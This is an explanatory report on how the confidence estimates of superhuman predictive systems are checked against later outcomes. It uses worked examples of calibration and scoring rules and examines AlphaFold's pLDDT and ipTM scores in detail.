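# Superhuman predictive systems whose confidence estimates were later checked against reality

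## What it takes to check a system's confidence

Some AI systems now predict protein shapes, the weather and the results of board games more accurately than human specialists. Many also give an estimate of confidence with their predictions. AlphaFold, a protein model from Google DeepMind, gives a confidence score for every part of a predicted structure. Weather models produce an ensemble of dozens of forecasts for the same day, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the outcome is. Chess engines give each position a numerical evaluation that can often be converted into chances of a win, draw or loss. Researchers have since compared many of these figures with what turned out to be true.

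A teacher can mark a student who claims to be 90% sure of an answer because the teacher knows the answer. No expert can mark the answers of a system that outpredicts them all, so at first sight it seems impossible to tell whether the system's "90% sure" means anything. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines how people can evaluate a superhuman model's decisions when human judgement is a poor substitute for the truth.

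Part of the method for checking these systems predates them. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) follows the statistician A. P. Dawid's principle that forecasts should be judged only by comparing them with outcomes, regardless of how they were produced. The person checking a system's confidence therefore doesn't need to understand how the system works or be good at forecasting.

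The US National Hurricane Center checks its human forecasters' confidence with the same arithmetic that would apply to a machine's. For each patch of disturbed weather, the forecasters estimate the chance that a tropical cyclone will form, in steps of 10%. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares 664 of these forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season with the storms that formed. The estimated chances of formation within two days were generally well calibrated, but seven-day estimates of 10% to 30% were too low.

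### Two forecasters and a hundred days

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. It only requires that stated confidence match the rate of success, so that about 80% of all claims given 80% confidence come true.

Suppose rain falls on 34 days out of 100. Ann knows only this base rate, so she gives a 34% chance of rain every morning. Ben studies the sky. On 30 mornings he says 90%, and it rains on 27 of those days; on the other 70 he says 10%, and it rains on 7. A reliability table groups each forecaster's days by the probability given and counts the rainy days in each group.

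| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 34% | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| Ben | 90% | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Ben | 10% | 70 | 7 | 10% |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts can help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Ann's forecasts lack discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones (here, wet days from dry ones), whatever its numerical values. One way to measure it is to repeatedly pick a rainy day and a dry day at random and count how often the rainy day had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 87% and Ann scores 50%, which is what random guessing would score.

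Another forecaster, Cleo, sorts the days exactly as Ben does but says 99% where he says 90%, and 1% where he says 10%. Her discrimination equals his, because discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts. Her calibration is worse, because it rains on only 90% of the days she gives a 99% chance of rain.

Ranking the three fairly with a single number requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the probabilities she believes. The distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0, is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 90% and says *x* expects a penalty of 0.9(1 − *x*) + 0.1*x*, which is smallest at *x* = 1, so she does best by exaggerating. If the distance is squared, her expected penalty becomes (*x* − 0.9)² + 0.09, which is smallest when she says 90%. The squared version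 is the Brier score, and lower is better.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) splits an average score of this kind into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happens, so in the example it is 0.224 for everyone.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
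| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.134 | 0.090 |
| Cleo | 0.008 | 0.134 | 0.098 |

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split beyond the Brier score to other proper scores, and to forecasts with any finite number of possible outcomes. It also shows that improving either part improves the score.

The penalty for false certainty depends on which scoring rule the tester picks. The Brier score penalises Cleo's overconfidence only lightly. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under this rule, Ben scores 0.33, Cleo 0.47 and Ann 0.64. If Cleo had said 0% on a single day when it rained, her average would be infinite. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 that Dimitriadis and colleagues reanalysed, the Korean Space Weather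 Agency did receive an infinite logarithmic score, although it ranked third of four on the Brier score.

A hundred days is also a small sample. If it rains on only 80% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that 30 such days will include 27 or more wet ones. Checking claims of 99.9% confidence takes thousands of cases, because a well-calibrated system is wrong on only about one such claim in a thousand.

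### Ranges, and what an average can hide

A forecaster expresses confidence in a quantity such as temperature as a range. Coverage is how often the truth falls inside the stated range. For example, a 90% temperature range should contain the observed temperature 90% of the time. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), who use this example in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, call a model calibrated only if its coverage is right at every level at once, including the 50% range as well as the 90% one.

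A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about current conditions. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of weather in which a computer first draws the state of the atmosphere and then scatters an outcome around it. One forecaster knows the state each time, and her 90% range is about 3.3 units wide. Another knows only the long-run climate and gives the same range every time, about 4.7 units wide. Both forecasters' ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time, so Gneiting and colleagues also ask for sharpness, meaning the narrowest ranges that calibration allows.

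In 2001, the meteorologist Thomas Hamill devised an example in which a forecaster hands each forecast at random to one of three students. One aims half a unit too high, one aims half a unit too low, and the third makes the ranges 30% too wide. Every forecast is wrong in a known way, but the errors cancel almost exactly, so the usual calibration check doesn't detect them. A system can therefore look well calibrated over all its cases while making systematic errors in every group of them. The remedy is to split the cases by region, type of protein or stage of the game, and check each group separately. Asch and colleagues checked three leading AI weather models this way and found poorer coverage in extreme weather than overall.

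A good overall score doesn't rule out this sort of failure either. Weather researchers mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for quantities, and Asch and colleagues point out that a model can score well on it and still be miscalibrated.

### Repairing a confidence score

Cleo's overconfidence is easy to correct. Anyone who has her record can read her "99%" as 90% and her "1%" as 10%, which makes her forecasts as good as Ben's. Adjusting reported confidence in this way, using cases whose outcomes are known, is called recalibration. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) recalibrated AlphaFold's scores for how proteins fit together in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. They used isotonic regression, which fits new values without reversing the order of the old ones, and obtained well-calibrated probabilities that a predicted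 contact surface exceeds a set quality threshold.

Ann gives every case the same number, so relabelling that number can't help her tell likely cases from unlikely ones. A score with good discrimination and bad calibration is therefore often more valuable than a well-calibrated score with poor discrimination, provided somebody has outcomes to recalibrate it with.

The correction works only while new cases resemble the old sample. If Cleo moves to a desert and keeps her habits, it may rain on half of her "99%" days, and the correction from her home town will mislead. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases people used to train or tune a system and the cases they later apply it to. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports around 100,000 proteins with an experimentally determined structure, against billions of known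 sequences. Laboratories did not choose those 100,000 at random, so the other proteins may differ greatly from them.

A correction to a system's confidence can be updated as new outcomes arrive. Asch and colleagues widen a model's 90% range after each miss and narrow it after each success. The widening step is nine times as large as the narrowing step, so the range stops drifting when one forecast in ten misses. The method works on any forecasting system but needs a steady supply of outcomes. Weather is unusual in providing one every day.

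### What "superhuman" means in each field

A system can be more accurate than every expert and still give inaccurate probabilities, so showing that it is superhuman doesn't show that its confidence estimates are reliable. Each field also uses a different comparison to judge whether a system is superhuman.

For proteins, the main test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. In the latest round's procedure (CASP, 2026), the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* distinguishes "server" groups, which run fully automated programs and have 72 hours, from "human" groups, which have two weeks for most targets and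 can use the servers' results as well as their own judgement.

In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 averaged 0.91 on the TM-score, which measures overall similarity to the true structure and has a maximum of 1. The two human groups that *Protein Structure Prediction* lists beside it averaged 0.74 and 0.71. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold2's median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold2 beat specialists who had sophisticated software of their own. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 the best single group on individual proteins was an automated server. For much of the contest's history, entries with human input had done better.

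CASP ranks estimates of accuracy as well as predicted structures. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that in the 2026 round a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first places in both.

Weather prediction systems are usually compared with other computer programs. Human forecasters have long relied on physics-based models, and the strongest of these for estimating uncertainty was ENS, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares ENS over 2023 with a version of GenCast, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind. GenCast had the better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on more than 96% of the targets.

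Hurricanes are the exception, because people issue an official forecast of each storm's path. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the 2025 Atlantic season the official three-day forecasts missed by 81.4 nautical miles on average and DeepMind's by 66.5. At five days the official forecasts were slightly more accurate. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 DeepMind led by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The human forecasters also had help from AI, since 2025 was the first season in which the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its real-time operations.

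Board games provide the clearest evidence of superhuman performance. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and later engines are far stronger. But Fluri and colleagues point out that, although anyone can see who won a game, no human can reliably say whether a particular move or evaluation along the way was correct.

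### Where the later truth comes from

The missing answers have come from laboratory experiments, the passing of time and exhaustive computation. Each of these settles the question without relying on an expert's opinion.

A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on where its atoms are, so biologists can use the pattern to determine a structure they could not have worked out by reasoning alone. Of the 101 targets in the 2024 round of CASP, Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 48 from X-ray crystallography and 49 from electron microscopy of frozen samples. Determining one structure can take months or years, and the result can still contain errors. For most single proteins, the best predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental uncertainty permits. *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16* describes places where a prediction fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's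 own structure did, although no entrant managed this consistently. When a confident prediction this accurate disagrees with the reference structure, the error may therefore be in the reference.

Checking a weather forecast can be as simple as waiting. Someone who cannot predict on Monday whether Friday will be wet can look out of the window on Friday, and because the forecast came first, the outcome cannot have influenced it. For whole storms and continents, though, the record of what happened is itself a reconstruction. The Hurricane Center's analysts redraw each storm's path afterwards and deliberately smooth it, so even the positions they reported in real time show a small error when measured against it. Asch and colleagues tested global models mostly against a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. The AI models had trained on earlier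 years of the same reanalysis, so the test does not expose errors that the reanalysis and the models share.

The rules of chess alone determine the result of every position under perfect play. When few pieces remain, a computer can find these results by working backwards from every possible checkmate, one move at a time, and store them in a table called a tablebase. Each step is simple enough for a beginner to verify, but there are too many steps for a grandmaster to work through. With more pieces on the board, there are too many positions for any computer to do this. A system's confidence then has to be checked against the results of games played from the position, which depend on the players as well as the position.

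## AlphaFold's confidence in single proteins, checked against structures solved later

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. AlphaFold 2 gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score is a forecast of another score, lDDT, which the residue would get if someone compared the prediction with a structure solved in a laboratory. pLDDT is easy to mistake for a percentage chance of being right, but it isn't one.

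### How lDDT marks a residue

lDDT stands for local distance difference test. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* (Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara, 2025) describes the version that AlphaFold 2 predicts, which represents each residue by a single backbone atom, the alpha carbon. To score a residue, a program finds every other alpha carbon within 15 ångströms (Å) of it in the experimental structure. It then measures the same distances in the prediction and calculates the share that differ from the experimental ones by no more than 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The residue's lDDT is the average of those four shares, multiplied by 100.

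Here is the calculation for an invented residue with five neighbours.

| Neighbour | True distance (Å) | Predicted distance (Å) | Difference (Å) | Tolerances met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | all four |
| B | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 1, 2 and 4 Å |
| C | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.3 | all four |
| D | 9.8 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 2 and 4 Å |
| E | 13.0 | 18.2 | 5.2 | none |

Two of the five distances are right to within 0.5 Å, three to within 1 Å, and four to within both 2 Å and 4 Å. The shares are 40%, 60%, 80% and 80%, which average 65%, so the residue scores 65. A real residue usually has dozens of neighbours in range.

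The score gives partial credit. A residue whose distances were all wrong by 0.7 Å would get 75, and one whose distances were all wrong by 1.5 Å would get 50. Errors above 4 Å get no credit, so neighbour E would lower the score just as much if the prediction had put it 50 Å away.

The score also ignores everything more than 15 Å from the residue. lDDT compares only distances, so it doesn't require laying one whole structure on top of the other, as older measures do. SWISS-MODEL's *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test* explains that these overlays cause trouble with proteins made of several domains, which are sections that fold independently. If each domain is right but they sit at the wrong angle to each other, no single overlay fits them all, and assessors have to compare the domains one by one.

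### How AlphaFold estimates its own score

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. In the process, it computes 384 numbers describing each residue. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) describes how a small extra network, the confidence head, uses those numbers to estimate lDDT. During training, the program calculates the true lDDT by comparing the predicted structure with the experimental one, then adjusts the head to bring its estimate closer. For a new protein, the head estimates lDDT in the same way, but there is no experimental structure to check the estimate against.

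AlphaFold's training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Jumper and colleagues used none released after 30 April 2018, so every later structure can be used for testing. AlphaFold runs five separately trained versions of its network on each protein and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score.

DeepMind divides AlphaFold's confidence scale at 50, 70 and 90. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) based the high-accuracy cutoff of 90 on side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Above 90, AlphaFold got the first side-chain angle right for 80% of residues in recently released structures. Above 70, the backbone is generally correct. Scores from 50 to 70 indicate low confidence. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues advise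 readers not to treat the predicted shape of long stretches below 50 as a structure.

### Structures released after the cut-off

To test the score, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used protein chains whose structures were released between the training cut-off and February 2021. They kept one chain from each group with similar sequences, prevented AlphaFold from consulting any structure released after the cut-off, and excluded the lowest-resolution experiments. That left 10,215 chains with 2,756,569 residues.

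The best-fit line is true lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9, so a residue with a pLDDT of 90 has an expected lDDT of 88.9, one with 70 has 69.6, and one with 50 has 50.3. Jumper and colleagues ran a similar check on the average scores of 10,795 whole chains and found a line just as close to the diagonal. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.73 for residues and 0.76 for chains.

Because pLDDT forecasts a quantity, calibration means that residues with a pLDDT near 80, for example, should have a true lDDT that averages about 80, and they do. Individual residues still vary around that average. The correlation of 0.73 has a square of 0.53, so pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in the true scores. AlphaFold also gives no range around its estimate, so we can't check how often the true score falls within one. A line fitted to all residues together can also hide groups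 whose errors cancel, as with Hamill's three students.

Verburgt and colleagues, working outside DeepMind, compared 530 models from DeepMind's public database with crystal structures of proteins that exist as single chains. Averaged over each model, pLDDT differed from the true lDDT by about 5 points. Some errors were much larger, in both directions. One 208-residue protein had an average pLDDT of 72, although its predicted structure was almost perfect, with a true average lDDT of 98. In human guanylate-binding protein 2, AlphaFold put a helix and a loop in the wrong place and gave them pLDDT scores between 81 and 91.

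Among residues whose true lDDT was below 50, 14% had a pLDDT above 90, and only a third had a pLDDT below 50. Verburgt and colleagues did not limit their test to structures released after AlphaFold's training cut-off, so it may include proteins from the training data. The 14% figure could be higher for new proteins.

The researchers suggest that such misses occur because the confidence head uses the same internal numbers that AlphaFold uses to build the structure, so a mistake in those numbers can make both the structure and its confidence estimate wrong. Their replacement head also uses data from a separate model of protein sequences and measures how much the structure changes when AlphaFold predicts it five times with some randomness. With this head, the 14% fell to 8%, so some of the errors that AlphaFold's own head misses are detectable.

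The 14% is a share of the residues that turned out to be wrong. A biologist with a new prediction needs to know instead what share of the residues scored above 90 are wrong.

### Going back to the X-ray data

That figure depends on a trustworthy reference. An X-ray experiment yields a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons in the crystal are. Crystallographers fit atoms into the map and deposit the resulting model in the archive. Some researchers argued that where AlphaFold's prediction differs from a deposited model, the prediction might be better.

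Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, checked AlphaFold's predictions against new density maps, which they made from the archived X-ray data without consulting the deposited models. They started with 215 structures from December 2021 to May 2022, all originally solved by a method typical of difficult cases, and kept the 102 with the best maps. They used AlphaFold predictions as the starting point for the maps, so any bias left in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

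The deposited models still fitted the maps far better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. In a few places the map was unclear, and AlphaFold's version could have been a shape the protein sometimes takes. But where the prediction and the deposited model clearly differed, the data usually supported the deposited model.

Terwilliger and colleagues then laid each prediction over the deposited model and measured the distances between matching alpha carbons. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. The structures in each pair differ because proteins are flexible and neighbouring molecules press on them.

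| pLDDT | Share of residues in the sample | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of one protein | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score sorts residues well, since errors grow with each step down the scale. But discarding every residue that scored below 90 would remove only about a third of those off by more than 2 Å. The top band is so large that it contains the other two-thirds (estimated by multiplying the columns).

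Terwilliger and colleagues attached each predicted side chain to the deposited backbone so that backbone errors would not count. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed from the deposited model by 1.5 Å or more, and 7% clearly contradicted the density map. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystal forms were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold was no more reliable for the residues that biologists care about most. Of the 733 residues mentioned by name in the publications describing these structures, 7% also contradicted the map.

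### Calibrated, and still 2 Å off

DeepMind found AlphaFold's confidence score well calibrated. Terwilliger and colleagues found that one in ten of the residues with the highest confidence were more than 2 Å out of place, but they consider the two results consistent. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two checks measured different things.

Suppose AlphaFold predicts both domains of a protein exactly right but bends the joint between them by 5 degrees too much. When the other domain is aligned with the true structure, a residue 40 Å from the joint is about 3.5 Å from its true position. All its neighbours within 15 Å have moved with it, so its distances to them haven't changed and its lDDT is 100. pLDDT doesn't measure confidence in the angle of the joint, so a pLDDT of 95 for that residue would be, if anything, slightly too low.

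The measurements show large-scale distortion in AlphaFold's predictions. In the parts with a pLDDT above 70, distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically wrong by 0.1 Å, which is also the typical difference between two crystal forms of the same protein. For atoms about 50 Å apart, the typical error grew to 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystal forms. Terwilliger and colleagues also used a program to bend each prediction smoothly towards the deposited model, which removes large-scale distortion but leaves local differences. This reduced the typical deviation of a whole chain from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, the same as between pairs of crystal forms after the same treatment.

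Bending the predictions raised their correlation with the density maps only from 0.56 to 0.67, still well short of 0.86, so many local details were wrong as well. The confidence scores can still be calibrated despite these errors, because calibration concerns averages. A group of residues can average 95 if most of them are almost perfect and a few score 30. The errors that Terwilliger and colleagues measured followed this pattern. A small number were very large, though still far more than a bell curve would produce. They recommend quoting the median error together with the share of residues that are badly wrong.

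How much a misplaced residue matters depends on the use. Someone comparing distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, can ignore an error of 1 Å, but the same error can mislead someone fitting a drug molecule into a pocket on the protein's surface. Neither user can tell directly from a pLDDT of 90 whether the prediction is accurate enough, because the score combines four error tolerances.

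Readers can use the table of errors to convert "pLDDT above 90" into "about a 90% chance of being within 2 Å", much as they could use Cleo's record to convert her "99%" into 90%. Like any recalibration, this holds only for cases like those in the sample, which was probably an easy one. The median difference between predictions and deposited models was 1.0 Å in this sample and 2.3 Å in DeepMind's much larger set of recent structures.

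AlphaFold has other scores for large-scale arrangement, such as the angle between two domains. Its predicted aligned error estimates, for each pair of residues, how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up on the other. Its predicted TM-score estimates overall similarity to the true structure. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and actual TM-scores on 151 long chains. A related score, ipTM, covers complexes of several proteins.

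None of the scores accounts for the protein's surroundings. AlphaFold 2 receives no information about bound drugs, metal ions or chemical modifications, all of which can change a protein's shape. Jumper and colleagues trained it to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so when a protein switches between two shapes, a high pLDDT for one is not evidence against the other.

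### Low scores and proteins without a fixed shape

Many proteins have stretches that never settle into one shape, which biologists call intrinsically disordered. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that these stretches make up between 37% and 50% of all residues in human proteins. No single predicted structure can be right for such a stretch, so a low confidence score there is correct.

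Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested how well pLDDT detects disordered residues on a standard benchmark of 178,124 residues. When one disordered and one ordered residue are picked at random, the disordered one has the lower pLDDT about 90% of the time. Ben scored 87% on the same measure for telling wet days from dry ones. pLDDT was competitive with the best specialised program they compared it with, although DeepMind had trained the confidence head only to predict lDDT.

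A low score can also have other causes. Some stretches take a definite shape only when attached to another protein, and AlphaFold 2 models one chain at a time. Others have a fixed structure that AlphaFold fails to predict. The score alone doesn't show which cause applies.

*Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) tries to separate them by looking at the shapes themselves. It surveys AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins and sorts residues with a pLDDT below 70 by two tests: whether they pack against the rest of the protein, and whether their bond angles are physically plausible. Three main types emerge:

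- "Barbed wire" consists of wide loops that touch nothing and have impossible geometry. It may be a default arrangement that remains where AlphaFold formed no real prediction.
- "Pseudostructure" looks like pieces of helix or strand, but the pieces are isolated and badly formed.
- "Near-predictive" regions are well packed and plausible, and some are nearly correct despite their low scores.

Discarding regions with a confidence score below 50 removes most of the barbed wire, but no cut-off can isolate pseudostructure, because it occurs at every score from 20 to 70.

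The near-predictive regions are a sign of underconfidence. AlphaFold gave very low confidence scores to one subunit of a human protein complex that helps start protein synthesis, yet the predicted shape lined up well with a structure from electron microscopy. It is hard to establish how common such cases are. The survey found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but the archive held an experimental structure covering much of the low-scoring part for only 35 of them.

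### Which proteins get solved

The same shortage affects every check described so far, because the solved proteins are a small and far from random share of those known. Before a protein's structure can enter the archive, researchers must produce the protein in quantity, purify it and prepare a usable sample. These steps often fail for proteins that are large, flexible or embedded in a membrane. According to *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, AlphaFold tends to give high-confidence predictions for proteins that fold stably and are easy to work with in experiments.

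In the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues used, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90 and 2% were below 70. Across all human proteins, 36% are above 90 and 42% are below 70. Solved structures also have gaps, because flexible parts leave no clear trace. Of about 4 million residues that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues examined in archived sequences, 15% were missing from the experimental structure. DeepMind's check left such residues out, because lDDT can't be calculated for a residue with no known position.

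Unsolved proteins contain fewer residues scored above 90 than solved ones, but AlphaFold's scores can still be calibrated if those residues are equally accurate in both groups. The risk is that the same score indicates lower accuracy on proteins that laboratories cannot solve. Testing this requires evidence other than a finished structure, some of which is available.

Chemists can treat living cells with a compound that ties two residues together only if they are close, and then identify the tied pairs. Each pair sets an upper limit on a distance inside the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, describes a study of this kind in human cells. For proteins with no experimental structure, AlphaFold's high-confidence models satisfied 92% of the limits within a chain, compared with 89% to 99% for experimental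 structures. This is good evidence that confident predictions for unsolved proteins are broadly right, but an upper limit on distance is too coarse a test to reveal errors of 2 Å.

*Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) presents less favourable evidence. It maps each structure by how many neighbours its residues have, so tightly and loosely packed proteins fall in different regions. Nearly all experimental structures of human proteins fall in one region. AlphaFold's predictions fill that region and several others, including a spot with many predictions but only 32 of 73,169 experimental structures, all of very small proteins.

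AlphaFold often predicts long helices in disordered regions that have no solved structure. Sarti and Cazals examined 273 proteins without solved structures in which other experiments had identified disordered parts. In the worst-affected group of proteins, AlphaFold had given up to 80% of the disordered residues a regular structure. They also built a program that rates how plausible each residue's surroundings are. In 15.8% of AlphaFold's models of human proteins, at least a tenth of the residues had both a pLDDT of 70 or more and a poor plausibility rating.

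That figure counts suspicious models, and some of them may be correct. Sarti and Cazals trained their program on labels they acknowledge are inexact, and call for tests on newly solved structures. A long helix sticking out from a protein can also be real. According to the survey of low-confidence regions, many confident helices of this kind form when the protein binds a partner or enters a membrane. Still, the suspicious models are concentrated where there are almost no experimental structures, so DeepMind's check could not have exposed a problem there.

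Newly solved structures will be a less reliable check on AlphaFold's confidence than earlier ones were, because laboratories now use AlphaFold to solve them. By January 2023, Kovalevskiy and colleagues had found about 850 archive entries linked to papers that used it. They also describe a separate study in which AlphaFold predictions provided a workable starting point for interpreting the X-ray data in 208 of 215 difficult cases. This method works only if the prediction is close to the true structure, so it mainly adds structures of proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. A check based on those structures would make AlphaFold's confidence estimates look more accurate than they are.

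## AlphaFold's confidence in complexes, altered sequences and unfamiliar proteins

Most proteins work by attaching to other molecules. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of two proteins correctly and still join them in the wrong place. pLDDT is a poor guide to this kind of mistake because it covers each residue's immediate surroundings. For complexes, users rely mainly on ipTM, a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how the parts fit together. Like pLDDT, ipTM is a prediction of another score, though it looks even more like a probability.

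### From predicted errors to ipTM

AlphaFold calculates ipTM from the predicted aligned error (PAE), its estimate of how far out of place each residue would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up on another residue. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) describes the calculation. An error of *d* ångströms scores 1/(1 + (*d*/*d*₀)²), where *d*₀ grows with the number of residues and is about 5.3 Å for a partner of 200. A perfectly placed residue scores 1, one that is 5.3 Å off scores 0.5, and one that is 10.6 Å off scores 0.2. Because the true errors are unknown, AlphaFold uses the expected score, given the probabilities it assigns to errors of different sizes. It averages this over all residues in the other chains, repeats the calculation for each choice of aligned residue, and keeps the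 highest average as the ipTM. The predicted TM-score, or pTM, averages over the whole structure instead. AlphaFold ranks its predictions of a complex by combining the two, with a weight of 80% on ipTM.

AlphaFold can give an ipTM of 0.5 when it predicts that the whole partner is about 5 Å out of place, or when it assigns equal probability to a perfect fit and a complete miss.

Once a laboratory has solved the structure, researchers usually grade the prediction with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted contact surface matches the real one. By convention, a prediction is acceptable from 0.23, medium quality from 0.49 and high quality from 0.80.

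According to the guidance on AlphaFold's public server, an ipTM above 0.8 indicates a high-quality prediction, a score below 0.6 suggests a failure, and anything in between could be either. Genz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions*, looked for a more precise rule using 223 pairs of different proteins. For AlphaFold 3, the best cutoff between incorrect and at least acceptable models was 0.70. This cutoff correctly classified 87% of the models that scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Genz and colleagues chose and tested it on the same complexes, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. They also left out antibodies, which are harder to predict.

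### Good ranking, misleading numbers

An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a target molecule, called its antigen. Elofsson and colleagues compared ipTM with DockQ for 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of 1,257 antibody–antigen complexes. They asked how well ipTM ranks the models and how accurate it is to read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success.

The calibration measure sorts the models into ten bands by stated probability and finds the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of models that passed. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more models.

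| DockQ needed to pass | How often a passing model has a higher ipTM than a failing one | Average gap, raw ipTM | Average gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 93% | 15 points | 3 points |
| 0.49 | 94% | 19 points | 1 point |
| 0.80 | 93% | 33 points | 1 point |

ipTM is excellent at separating good models from bad ones, but its raw values are too high when read as probabilities, especially for the strictest quality standard. Some error is unavoidable because, among models with a given ipTM, more are acceptable than high-quality, and a single number can't equal both shares. An earlier score, pDockQ2, which Elofsson had helped to fit directly to DockQ, has the same problem.

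Elofsson and colleagues therefore used isotonic regression to fit a separate correction for each threshold. In an invented sample of ten predictions, sorted from lowest to highest ipTM, the results are fail, fail, pass, fail, fail, pass, pass, fail, pass, pass. The method first gives each prediction its own success rate, 0% for a fail and 100% for a pass. Wherever a prediction has a higher rate than the next one up, the method merges the two and gives both their combined success rate. It repeats this until the rate never falls as ipTM rises.

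| ipTM of cases with the same final rate | Passed | Average ipTM | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.48 | 0 of 2 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 0.62 | 33% |
| 0.74, 0.81, 0.86 | 2 of 3 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.90, 0.96 | 2 of 2 | 0.93 | 100% |

Someone who read the raw scores as probabilities would have expected seven of the ten to pass, but only five did. A new prediction with an ipTM of 0.80 now gets a 67% chance of passing. The 0% and 100% estimates are each based on only two cases. Elofsson and colleagues fitted 269,105 older models of 7,045 complexes, so their steps were much finer. The method keeps the predictions in the same order, apart from creating some ties, so discrimination stays almost unchanged.

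A correction to confidence scores reflects the sample it was fitted to. Elofsson and colleagues fitted one to predictions of 1,922 varied complexes, where it worked well, and then applied it unchanged to 304 complexes from AlphaFold's public database.

| DockQ needed to pass | Average gap, raw ipTM | Average gap, borrowed correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 10 points | 12 points |
| 0.49 | 9 points | 16 points |
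| 0.80 | 31 points | 8 points |

At two of the three thresholds, users would have done better to leave the scores alone. Only the comparison with solved structures revealed the problem, because ipTM still ranked the 304 complexes nearly as well as before.

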